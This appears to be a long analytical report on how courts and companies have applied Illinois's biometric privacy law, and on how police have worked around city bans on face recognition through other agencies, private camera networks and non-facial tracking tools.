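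The lawmakers thus wanted both to protect people from a loss they could not repair and to make them comfortable enough to use the technology. The findings give no reason for excluding photographs, though a law that covered them would have required signed releases for family photographs. The lawmakers probably excluded hospitals and banks because federal privacy laws already governed them. *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, infers the same motive for the health clause.

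### Measurements taken from photographs

Google Photos measures the faces in users' pictures to group pictures of the same person. Joseph Weiss, a user, and Lindabeth Rivera, a non-user whose friend had uploaded pictures of her, sued Google in 2016. Google argued that the Act covered only scans of people who were physically present, not measurements taken from photographs.

Google's argument depended on whether a face template is biometric information or a biometric identifier. If it is biometric information, the exclusion of photographs also excludes the template, because the template derives from a photograph. If it is itself a "scan of face geometry", it is an identifier, and only the photograph is excluded. Judge Edmond Chang of the Northern District of Illinois chose the second reading in *Rivera et al v. Google, Inc* (2017). According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that advances in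 technology had led Illinois to pass the Act, so legislators were unlikely to have limited the definition by how companies take the measurements.

Later that year another federal judge in Illinois ruled the same way against Shutterfly, a photo-printing service. According to Biometric Update's *Illinois judge refuses to dismiss Shutterfly face recognition privacy suit*, the plaintiff lived in Florida and had never used the site; a friend had uploaded his picture. *Face Scanning Lawsuit Against Shutterfly Survives Motion to Dismiss*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that the law's exclusion of photographs should have been "the beginning and the end of the analysis".

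That is a fair reading of the second definition taken alone, but in practice it would leave the words "scan of face geometry" with little effect. Nearly all face recognition starts from an image, so a company could photograph people first, measure their faces from the photographs and never need consent.

Google won its federal case in December 2018 on another ground. According to Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit*, the judge found that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown the concrete injury federal courts require. A ruling on federal standing does not stop people from suing in state court, and Google later agreed to pay $100 million to settle a case there.

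Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, launched in 2010, compared faces in uploaded photos with stored templates of the uploader's friends. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court let users' class action under the Illinois Act go ahead, and the company settled for $650 million. In November 2021 Facebook announced it would shut down the system worldwide and delete more than a billion templates. It cited public concern about the technology and unsettled regulation in general, so the Illinois Act was at most one of several reasons.

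### Numbers that cannot name anyone

Facebook had also scanned people without accounts, including Clayton Zellmer, who sued after friends uploaded pictures of him. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the software found, cropped, centred and scaled a face, then turned it into a string of numbers that Facebook called a face signature. It compared the signature with the templates of the uploader's friends who had switched face recognition on, then deleted it a tiny fraction of a second after creating it.

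The trial judge had ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, reasoning that nobody could obtain consent from every stranger in a photograph. The appeals court disagreed because the Act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which includes strangers' data, even if the consequences are awkward.

Meta won anyway, because the court held that an identifier must be able to identify someone. A scan of face geometry that cannot do so is outside the Act, even though the Act lists such scans as identifiers. Zellmer pointed out that a face signature could predict age and gender. The court answered that age and gender narrow the possibilities but do not identify a person, and that the software had once matched Zellmer, a man, to a woman.

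The result depended largely on how Facebook had designed its system. Facebook used the same kind of signature to recognise people whose templates it had, but Zellmer stayed anonymous because it had no template of him and kept no signature to compare with one later. A company that stored strangers' signatures would be in a weaker position, since a single labelled photograph might be enough to identify one of them. The court did not decide whether deleting a signature almost immediately would have been enough on its own to put Facebook outside the Act.

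Quick deletion gave people in Zellmer's position much of what the legislature wanted, because a deleted number cannot be stolen, but it did not give them notice or a choice.

*Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, questioned how influential the ruling would be, because a West Coast court was interpreting an Illinois statute. Judges have since accepted the ability to identify someone as the test but have not always been willing to decide the question before trial. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reported that a California federal judge let a voiceprint suit proceed because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained the plaintiff's recordings in a form that could identify her.

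### Data that stays on the phone

A company "in possession" of biometric data must publish a destruction schedule, and one that collects, captures or otherwise obtains the data must get consent. The Act defines none of these words. Whether they apply to a phone's maker when the data never leaves the phone has become the question about the Act's wording with the most at stake.

Apple's Touch ID and Face ID unlock a phone by fingerprint or face. In *Barnett v. Apple Inc* (Illinois Appellate Court, 2022), three users argued that Apple possessed their fingerprint or face measurements because it owned the software, updated it remotely and barred users from reaching the stored data. They accepted that the features were optional, that the data stayed on their own devices and that they could delete it at any time. The court took possession to mean control and ruled for Apple. It said that the users'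 argument "equates the product with the company" and that Apple seemed to have designed the features "almost with the express purpose of handing control to the user".

*Barnett* left open which of those facts mattered most, because all of them favoured Apple. Only some of them favoured Samsung in a later case about its Gallery app. The app scans each saved photo for faces, makes a template of each face and groups matching pictures, and users alleged that they could not switch this off. The Seventh Circuit ruled against them in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* in August 2026 because they had not plausibly alleged that the templates left their phones, or that Samsung could access, change or use them. The judges compared the app to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a sitter, because the artist keeps the portrait and the manufacturer has no control over it.

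The court declined to follow *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), in which a federal judge let a suit over Apple's Photos app proceed because users allegedly could neither delete their face data nor disable the feature. After *Samsung*, where the data is stored matters more than whether the user had a choice. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) calls the decision a significant development for device makers and app developers.

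Neither ruling does much to protect the other people in a user's photos. Someone who sets up Face ID scans their own face, but a photo gallery also measures the faces of friends and passers-by, whom the *Zellmer* court had counted among those the Act protects. If the phone's owner is the one collecting the data, the owner might have the duty to get consent, because the Act's definition of a private entity includes "any individual". Read literally, the Act would then require a man who photographs his cousins at a wedding to get their signed consent. The judges in the *Samsung* case did not discuss this, and it is hard to believe anyone intended it in 2008. But if neither the owner nor the manufacturer has the duty, nobody has to get consent from the people photographed.

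The ongoing suit that began as *Hazlitt* shows where on-device storage may stop protecting a company. Apple copies encrypted face data between a user's devices through its own servers, and it argued that it could not control data it could not read. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected this argument on 30 September 2026, ruling that being able to lock, move or delete the data is enough for control. She left three questions for trial: whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on devices, whether they are scans of face geometry, and whether they can identify anyone. Nobody disputes that Apple obtained no written consent. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reports that three classes of users won certification in June. The September order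 removed one, whose claim rested only on cropped photos.

Apple introduced Touch ID in 2013, before the wave of suits over face tagging began, and locked fingerprint data in a separate part of the chip. Protecting the data from hackers was reason enough for this design, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Act drove face recognition onto the phone. The rulings have since given other companies a design to copy. In Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s Illinois Biometric Privacy Win Expands Compliance Tools*, defence lawyers said they could use the facts of *Barnett* when advising clients. Biometric Update's *Apple wins US biometric privacy case on appeal* described the decision as showing businesses how to comply and still sell biometric features. There is no good public record of a company saying that it moved its matching onto the device because of the Act.

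For the phone's owner, on-device matching is close to what the legislature wanted. If Pay By Touch had kept each fingerprint on the customer's own keyring, its bankruptcy would not have put any of them up for sale. Face ID is therefore hardly avoision by Yew and colleagues' test. A photo gallery that measures the face of everyone its owner photographs, with no way to turn the feature off, is a harder case. It creates no central database, but it removes the choice that the consent requirement was meant to provide.

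### Where a scan takes place

The Act does not say that it applies outside Illinois, and Illinois courts do not assume that a state law does. This matters when a computer in another state measures the face or voice of someone in Chicago. In *Rivera*, Google argued that the suit would apply Illinois law outside the state. National Law Review's *Biometric Data Claims against Google Survive* says Judge Chang "essentially punted" by leaving the question until the parties had exchanged evidence. The court in *Patel* thought it reasonable to infer that the legislature meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the activity happened elsewhere.

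A newer ruling, *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*, goes the other way. Illinois residents had phoned John Hancock, a financial services company, which sent the calls through Amazon's call-centre service and checked callers' identities by voiceprint. ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (2026) reports that the court upheld the dismissal because the conduct had not occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The callers were there, but Amazon processed the calls in Northern Virginia, the voice company Pindrop worked from Georgia, and John Hancock operated from Massachusetts.

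If other courts follow this ruling, a company could stay outside the Act by choosing where to put its servers. Amazon did not choose its site to avoid the Act, since it was running cloud computers in Northern Virginia before the Act existed, but the next company to choose a site will know about the ruling. Face ID leaves the data with its owner, whereas sending a voiceprint to another state gives the caller no protection. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the legislature's concern that people cannot replace their fingerprints, because a leak harms the person wherever the server is.

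### Sunglasses, voice checks and exams

The exemptions for health and finance have covered products that the 2008 legislators probably did not anticipate. In 2023 a federal judge held that the exemption for patients in a health care setting covered Dior's virtual try-on tool, which scans a shopper's face to show how non-prescription sunglasses would look (Inside Class Actions, *Dior's Virtual Try-On Tool Fits in BIPA Healthcare Exemption, Illinois Court Says*, 2023).

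Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses marketed for eye strain, tried the same defence for a similar tool. The Illinois Appellate Court rejected it in 2024 because an online shop is not a health care setting. When Gunnar was sued again, this time in federal court, it relied on the other half of the clause, arguing that it had collected the data for treatment under HIPAA. It won at first, but in July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, reversed. According to Quarles, the court called the tool "aesthetic, not medical" and reasoned that a company claiming the exemption must itself comply with HIPAA.

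This reading fits the likely purpose, since it exempts companies that another privacy law already binds. The case has gone back for evidence. Quarles asks whether a company could voluntarily adopt HIPAA's rules to become exempt from the Illinois Act, a question retailers' lawyers are likely to consider.

Courts have extended the financial exemption to voice-checking companies that are not banks. In the Amazon case, the trial judge held that the exemption covers financial institutions but not companies that merely serve them, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit*. Pindrop still qualified because federal banking rules class identity checks in financial transactions as closely related to banking, which made Pindrop a financial institution itself. The appeals court agreed. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit also exempted Nuance, which supplied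 voice identification to a financial planning company, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026).

Universities have benefited from the same clause. When exams moved online during the pandemic, many used proctoring software that watched students through their webcams, and students sued several of them in Illinois for scanning faces without consent. Federal judges dismissed suits against Northwestern, DePaul and Bradley. Federal regulators treat universities as financial institutions under the 1999 law because universities make or administer student loans, and lending is a financial activity. The exemption applies to the whole institution, so it covers face scans taken during exams as well as loan records.

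Students still had some protection, because they could sue the software companies. A federal education law also treats biometric records as personal information and restricts how universities disclose them, but it gives students no right to sue and does not require consent before a scan. The universities had been lending to students long before exams were monitored by webcam, and they found the exemption after the lawsuits began, so they had not set out to avoid the law.

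The exemption for government contractors protects them only "when working for" a public body. Truck drivers may go ahead with a suit over fingerprint scans at Union Pacific despite the exemption, according to *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit* (Bilyk, 2026).

### Features that stop at the state line

Some companies have responded to the Act by withholding products or features from Illinois, and these exclusions are its clearest documented effects on products. Examples include a feature Google offered in its Arts & Culture app in January 2018, which matched a user's selfie to a museum portrait, and Sony's Aibo, a robot dog that learns to recognise the people around it. Another is the feature in cameras and doorbells from Google's Nest and Amazon's Ring that can tell the owner which familiar person is at the door.

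| Product | Whose face it scans | Where the company withheld it | Could that person sign first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's art selfie match | The user's own | Illinois and Texas | Yes, on the same screen |
| Nest's familiar-face alerts | Anyone near the camera | Illinois | The household could, visitors rarely |
| Ring's Familiar Faces | Anyone near the camera | Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon | The household could, visitors rarely |
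| Sony's Aibo | The household and its guests | Illinois | The household could, guests rarely |

The evidence that the law caused these gaps is strong. The same products were on sale at the same time in neighbouring states. Ring's exclusions match places with relevant rules, including Texas, which has a biometric law enforced by its attorney general, and Portland, which restricts private use of face recognition. Sony explained its own exclusion by saying that its robot dog's analysis of faces might count as biometric information under the Illinois Act.

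The Act comes close to requiring doorbell makers to withdraw face recognition in Illinois, because a maker would need a signed release from a courier before the camera measured the courier's face, which a doorbell can't get. Withdrawing the feature protects couriers there but removes a convenience for homeowners. Makers might now be able to offer it through on-device matching, if they could design the product so that only the homeowner controlled the templates.

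The art selfie is different because the person scanned was the person holding the phone, so Google could have shown a notice and asked the user to agree. It probably kept the feature out of Illinois because a mistake would have been so expensive. Hypothetically, if 100,000 people in Illinois used a free app whose consent screen left out one required statement, damages of $1,000 each would total $100 million. Withdrawing in such a case denies people a feature they would happily have agreed to use, and it works against the legislature's wish to make people comfortable with biometrics.

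A company can exclude a state most easily when its product is tied to a home address. A post on Goldman's blog raised the question of how easily Shutterfly could stop scanning photos in Illinois, which is difficult because an uploaded photo does not reveal where the people in it live. The trial judge in *Zellmer* thought that a duty to non-users would have forced Facebook to abandon Tag Suggestions everywhere.

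### Clearview's customers

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs of strangers from websites, made a face template from each, and sold searches that could identify an unknown face. The Illinois law required a signed release, which Clearview could not have obtained from everyone in its database. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups representing abuse survivors, immigrants and sex workers sued the company in an Illinois court in 2020.

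The parties settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to deal with Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years. It would let Illinois residents block searches for their faces and stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. Federal agencies and police forces in other states could remain customers.

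This division follows the Act's boundary. Public agencies are not "private entities", and the contractor exemption gave Clearview an argument that its work for them was also outside the Act. The settlement does not establish whether that argument was right. The ACLU won a temporary bar on Illinois police using Clearview, which the Act did not plainly guarantee, but gave up the chance of a judgment against the database itself.

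The concession changed little for Clearview, which had already announced in 2020 that it was cancelling private accounts. Its lawyer, Floyd Abrams, said the settlement required no material change to its business. Under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity, Clearview had thus moved into the government exemption before the settlement confined it there. Gasche's *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement* reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed $10 million in contracts with companies including Clearview in September 2025, and judges the Act ineffective at regulating police use of face recognition.

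In March 2025 a federal judge approved an unusual settlement of a separate nationwide class action against Clearview. Because Clearview could not afford a large payment, the settlement gave the people in its database a claim worth 23 per cent of the company. Their payout will depend on the company's value, and so largely on its sales to governments.

### One recovery per person

The Illinois law allows damages "for each violation". In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a case about employees who scanned a fingerprint to see their pay stubs, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arose with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. According to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Reins In BIPA Exposure*, the court acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but left the policy question to the legislature.

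Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as a single violation with at most one recovery. The same limit applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is a valid release. Levenfeld Pearlstein, a law firm, gives the example of Reginald Clay, who alleged that his employer had scanned his fingerprint 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million. Under the amendment, he could recover at most $5,000 in total, unless he proved a larger actual loss.

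Three trial judges had held that the new rule did not apply to suits already under way. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit reversed them in Clay's case against his employer, Union Pacific. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy and not what counts as a violation, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expected settlements to shrink. State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, so a plaintiff with an older claim still has a reason to prefer state court.

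The legislature changed the liability for violating the law but not the definitions that determine what it covers. Other proposals would have narrowed that coverage. The ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* lists bills to exempt private entities with five or fewer employees and to exempt dating services that collect biometrics for "security purposes".

If per-scan damages had been the main reason to keep products out of Illinois, some of them should have come back after the August 2024 amendment. Ring's case suggests that the lower damages are still high enough to keep products out. Ring introduced Familiar Faces in December 2025, sixteen months after the amendment, but did not offer it in Illinois. The company still has no way to get a courier's signed consent through a doorbell, and damages of $1,000 for each visitor add up quickly.

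## City bans on police face recognition, 2019 to 2026

City bans on face recognition do almost the reverse of the Illinois biometric law, which covers private companies and exempts state and local agencies. San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019. It applied to the police and other city departments, but not to businesses, private individuals or federal officers at airports and ports, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* reported. A city council controls its own staff and has no authority over federal officers, so a ban on use by city departments was the obvious place to begin.

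About 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020 and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. No city added a ban in 2022 or 2023, and some repealed theirs. Many councils acted because the software made more mistakes with the faces of people of colour. MacMillan (2024), in the Washington Post, found lawsuits over arrests of at least seven innocent Americans where face recognition had played a part in the arrest. Six of them were Black.

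A typical police search starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera. Software compares the face with a database of known faces, often millions of them, and returns a list of candidates, from which an officer picks. An officer whose department doesn't have the software can email the picture to anyone who has it and get the same list back.

### What the ordinances forbid

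San Francisco's ordinance makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or information obtained from it. The first version unintentionally covered many ordinary smartphones, because they can unlock by recognising their owner's face. A department that issued such phones possessed the banned technology even if all its staff used passcodes.

In December 2019, San Francisco amended its ordinance to let a department keep a device with face recognition if the manufacturer built the feature in, nobody can delete it, the city needs the device's other functions, and the department neither acquired the device for face recognition nor uses the feature. Anyone buying such a device must first record in writing that it meets these conditions, and the department must certify each year that it is complying. Berkeley dealt with the same problem by exempting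 "personal communication devices".

San Francisco's ban now refers to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, those words leave out an officer's own phone. They might also leave out a search that another agency runs on its own computers, but that reading is hard to defend because the ordinance excuses results that a department receives by accident, an exception that would be unnecessary if the ban never covered outside results.

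Bans commonly excuse departments for results they did not request. In San Francisco, a department does not break the ban by receiving or using such a result, as long as it logs the event in an annual report. The Berkeley Municipal Code's *City Council Approval Requirement* similarly permits evidence about a specific crime if the city had "not intentionally solicited" it. Berkeley also orders staff to destroy accidental results promptly and not use them for any purpose, but adds that nothing in the chapter limits their use in a criminal investigation, which cancels most of the order.

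Without some exception of this kind, police would break the law by opening an email that contained a face recognition result they hadn't requested. But the exception also makes the legality of a result depend on whether someone asked for it, which is hard to prove when the officers who sent and received it know each other.

### Searches by another agency

In early 2021, The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans. Officials in six of the cities had said that police could still get face recognition results from outside sources.

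| City | Where officials said results could come from | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Systems run by other governments | A clause in the ordinance |
| Boston | Other agencies | A similar clause |
| Alameda, California | Other agencies, such as the FBI | A similar clause |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Businesses | A police spokesman's reading |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Other police agencies, but not businesses | A police spokesman's reading |
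| Northampton, Massachusetts | Other agencies and businesses | The police chief's reading |

Pittsburgh wrote its exemption into the ordinance, and the council knew what it was voting for. Ricky Burgess, a council member, told colleagues that the city was already using face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and called the ordinance "simply for window dressing". He voted for it under protest. In Northampton, the meaning of the ordinance is disputed. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, pointed out that it has no carve-outs and forbids the city to spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time. If he is right, the practice the police chief described breached the ordinance.

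The survey recorded what officials believed they could do. For what officers did, the best evidence is MacMillan's, from two cities with strict wording.

San Francisco's police told the city's Board of Supervisors about at least five requests for face recognition searches since the ban took effect. In 2020 and 2021 two officers asked a fusion centre (an office where several agencies pool intelligence) to help identify suspects in robberies, an aggravated assault and stabbings, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance and the department had not authorised them. The city did not penalise the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

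Austin's council had tried to block this route in advance. Its 2020 resolution forbids city employees to use face recognition or any "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger approved by the city manager. But the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, subscribed to Clearview AI. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times to ask for a search. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results though it was not clear that anyone in Austin had asked for them. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, whose name had spread among Austin police. At least one Austin officer wrote back to confirm a match.

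An Austin police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor the city had authorised these uses. Because the resolution covers the information as well as the software, even the results Austin police had not clearly requested were not allowed. Both cities' requests were therefore breaches rather than uses of a loophole. They would count as evasion only if the officers also meant to conceal them. San Francisco's police had disclosed their five requests, while Austin's came to light through public records requests and unnamed sources.

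The Leander searches also strained Clearview's terms, which forbid customers to share their access with other agencies. In 2023 the company told customers it would restrict the exporting of results, but the Leander officer kept pasting images into emails.

It is less certain that the bans caused the requests, because police forces without a ban also ask their neighbours for help when they cannot afford the software. A good test would compare Austin's requests to Leander before and after 2020, or compare Austin with a similar Texan city that has no ban, but no such comparison seems to exist. Thirteen searches in 20 months is also a small number for a large city, though reporters may not have found them all.

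A request that does not mention face recognition is a harder case. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a bulletin with a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre outside the city's jurisdiction, ran the picture through its face recognition software and sent back a name. The police said they had not asked for a search and officers had recognised the man themselves. Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, later said officers commonly sent out such bulletins expecting another agency to run the search. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

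Nobody has settled which of them was right. But the centre's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that it runs a face search whenever it receives a request to identify someone. An officer who knows that and sends a bulletin is in effect requesting a face search. After the case became public, the department said it would not be able to use such identifications in future.

Sena makes the strongest police argument for the practice. He told MacMillan that when his centre finds a possible murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". To follow a ban that applies only within the city, he would have to withhold a name from the detectives who most need it because of a policy his own agency never adopted. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, made a related argument after investigators used face recognition to find rioters who had stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. He had already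 pushed for exceptions to a statewide restriction before he would sign it. Police also stress that a match is only a lead, which officers must confirm by other means.

Because police treat a match as a lead, investigators seldom mention it in their reports, and in most places prosecutors need not tell the defendant about it, so a breach of a ban stays hidden unless someone asks for the emails. A ban also doesn't affect searches made before it. Milwaukee's police stopped using face recognition in February 2026. In September, Blake (2026) reported in *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* that prosecutors there were still pursuing cases that had involved it, and that it was unclear whether the police had always told defence lawyers.

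Austin has since passed a broader law. In February 2026 the council ordered city staff to draft an ordinance on surveillance technology of every kind, and it adopted the result on 23 April, according to Citizen Portal's *Austin Council adopts 'Trust Act' to add privacy reviews* (2026). The city must now assess the effect on privacy and publish a summary of the contract before the council votes on a purchase. These requirements apply only to purchases, so the 2020 wording is still the main protection against an officer emailing a friend in Leander for a face recognition search.

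### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020, a month after local reporters revealed that the police had been using it despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). The ban lasted less than two years. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request face searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). A second ordinance in August added safeguards. Its sponsors had wanted a judge to approve each request, but the council dropped the idea after the city's criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough (The Lens, *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

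The resulting rules deliberately slowed searches. *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the steps. An investigator first had to exhaust other ways of identifying the suspect and then get a supervisor's permission. The supervisor sent the picture to a state fusion centre, where several analysts had to agree on a match before anyone reported it. Police could use the technology only in cases of violent crime or missing people, and never for general tracking of people in public. They could, however, ask a third party for evidence about a specific crime and use face recognition evidence that someone volunteered.

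Few officers found this useful. A 2023 audit counted 19 requests, one of which produced a helpful match. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because results came late and rarely identified anyone.

Project NOLA, a non-profit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009, already offered a much faster service. It gathers video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private buildings. In 2022 Lagarde added live face recognition, which the EU's AI Act largely forbids police to use in public places. About 200 of the cameras can now run it. The software compares passers-by with a "hot list" of roughly 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde chose others himself because he believed they were involved in serious crime. From 2023, officers who had installed the group's app received a name and a location on their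 phones when a listed person walked past a camera, and could then make an arrest.

Project NOLA had no contract with the city, so officers could receive its alerts without approval from the council or a purchasing office. The alerts played a part in dozens of arrests before the Washington Post disclosed them in May 2025. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused them in April, after one of her captains questioned whether they were lawful. By then the Post had been requesting records for two months.

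The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* says the gap arose because the 2022 rules were written on the assumption that police would do the searching. That is true of much of the procedure, but the council had also forbidden police to use face recognition to track people in public, whoever owned the cameras. A standing alert about anyone on a list looks very much like that kind of tracking. The permission to use volunteered evidence is a weak defense, since an officer who installs an app to receive alerts has asked for them. The live alerts were therefore probably a breach. Lagarde says Kirkpatrick had earlier assured him that the alerts were within the rules, and if so, the officers had some reason to think the same.

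The tips that continued after the pause are closer to a true gap. Lagarde keeps track of whom the police are looking for, adds those people to his list and sends the department what he calls "unsolicited" tips when a camera spots them, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). He also continued to run searches for state police and federal agencies, which the city's ordinance does not cover. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a possible "shell game" with constitutional limits on police tracking and compared it to buying files from data brokers.

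Documents released since then suggest that officers requested searches as well as receiving tips. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), written for the ACLU, describes thousands of pages of police records obtained by Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher. As late as November 2025, seven months after the pause, officers were emailing photographs to Lagarde for his system to find the people in them. One officer wanted footage of a suspect carrying a particular bag before a robbery. Stanley presumes that this continues, but Wollenweber has received no records from after November.

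Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, saying that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. But the 2022 rules are mostly about sending photographs to the state's analysts, who run the software for the officers. If asking someone else for a search were not a use, those rules would have had almost nothing to regulate. San Francisco's ban leaves less room for this argument because it also includes the verbs "obtain" and "access".

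Kirkpatrick's position is more consistent than her department's. She has told the council she wants live face recognition. The police used face recognition to identify one of ten men who broke out of the city jail in May 2025, and supporters credit the camera network with part of a marked fall in crime. But Kirkpatrick wants the city to run the system, with limits such as a ban on identifying protesters. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she told NPR. Lagarde answers that his network is more accountable because anyone who hosts a camera can unplug it. The people who walk past the cameras have no such control. As a private body, Project NOLA is also not subject to many of the public records rules that apply to the police.

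The council has not chosen between them. In 2025, two members proposed an ordinance that would have allowed live alerts from third parties, with reporting duties. After several postponements, Oliver Thomas, one of its sponsors, withdrew it in August. His campaign told Axios that it needed further study, partly because of a new state law on immigration enforcement (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said the plan for a city-run system had stalled over a similar concern that state or federal agencies could take control of anything the city built. Without a new rule, she said, "we've defaulted to a private model."

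Project NOLA, a private group, has sometimes limited what the city's police could see. It cut off their remote access to its cameras in September 2025, after homicide footage reached a television production company. It restored the access after Kirkpatrick visited in November, but left the live face alerts off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

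On 31 August 2026 New Orleans, though short of money, announced that it would not apply to the Justice Department's $300 million Model Cities programme, again out of fear of federal control. The programme pays for high-tech policing, but in return cities must cooperate with federal priorities, including deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*).

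### Tracking people by their clothes and build

Police can also follow someone on video without measuring the face. Veritone, a video analytics company, sells a tool called Track that searches footage for people by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories. An investigator can search for someone in a red coat with a backpack, and the software builds a timeline of that person's movements across cameras. In May 2025 it worked only on recorded video, though the company expected to offer live tracking within a year. Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025).

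Of the products in this section, Track has the clearest evidence of motive. Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, said that "the whole vision behind Track" began with the question of how to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* noted that the company also advertises that Track works without personally identifiable information and presents compliance with privacy laws as a selling point.

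Veritone designed Track with bans in mind, but the idea that bans lead police to switch to it is still a prediction. The company has clients in California, where San Francisco and Oakland have near-total bans, but it is not known whether any police force bought Track because a ban stopped it from using face recognition. Track would also be useful in a city with no ban, because it can follow a person whose face is masked or too blurred to match.

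Veritone tells critics that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of long videos, not a system of general surveillance. The tool does save time for an officer who would otherwise watch forty hours of footage to find one red coat. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU objects that it lets police search video they would never have watched. He adds that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter is about as easy to follow as someone whose face the software can recognize.

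Under the test that Yew and colleagues proposed, whether Track counts as avoision depends on why a city banned face recognition. Track defeats a ban meant to stop people from being followed around the city. The answer is less clear if the ban was meant to prevent arrests based on a wrong name, because Track does not by itself identify anyone by name. An officer who has followed a coat across six cameras still has to find out who is wearing it. Concern about racial bias also remains, because Track uses skin tone to help distinguish people, though customers cannot search by it.

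Laws written around "biometric data" mostly don't cover products like Track, since the term usually refers to fixed traits such as faces, fingerprints or gait. Even the Illinois Act, which has led to many lawsuits, excludes descriptions of height and hair colour. A rule about surveillance in general works better. Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026) told staff to cover any device or software "used, designed, or primarily intended to monitor", which would probably include Track. The withdrawn New Orleans proposal also covered "characteristic tracking technology", according to Action Network's *Stop Ordinance 35125*, a campaign against it. But the proposal was meant to set out when police could use such tools.

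San Francisco, by contrast, has loosened its rules for police use of new surveillance technology. City departments normally need the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy before they use such technology. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police start first and submit the policy within a year. They may then continue unless the Board votes to disapprove the policy. The face recognition ban did not change, so the police can now use a tool that does the same job without faces for up to a year before the Board must see a policy for it.

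### Federal apps for local police

Police in Austin and New Orleans sent photographs elsewhere and received the results, but the federal government also offered some local officers the software itself. In November 2025, 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants* reported that Customs and Border Protection had released an app called Mobile Identify for local forces that work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). By February 2026 the app was no longer in Google's store, and Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, said it was unclear which police departments used it, if any.

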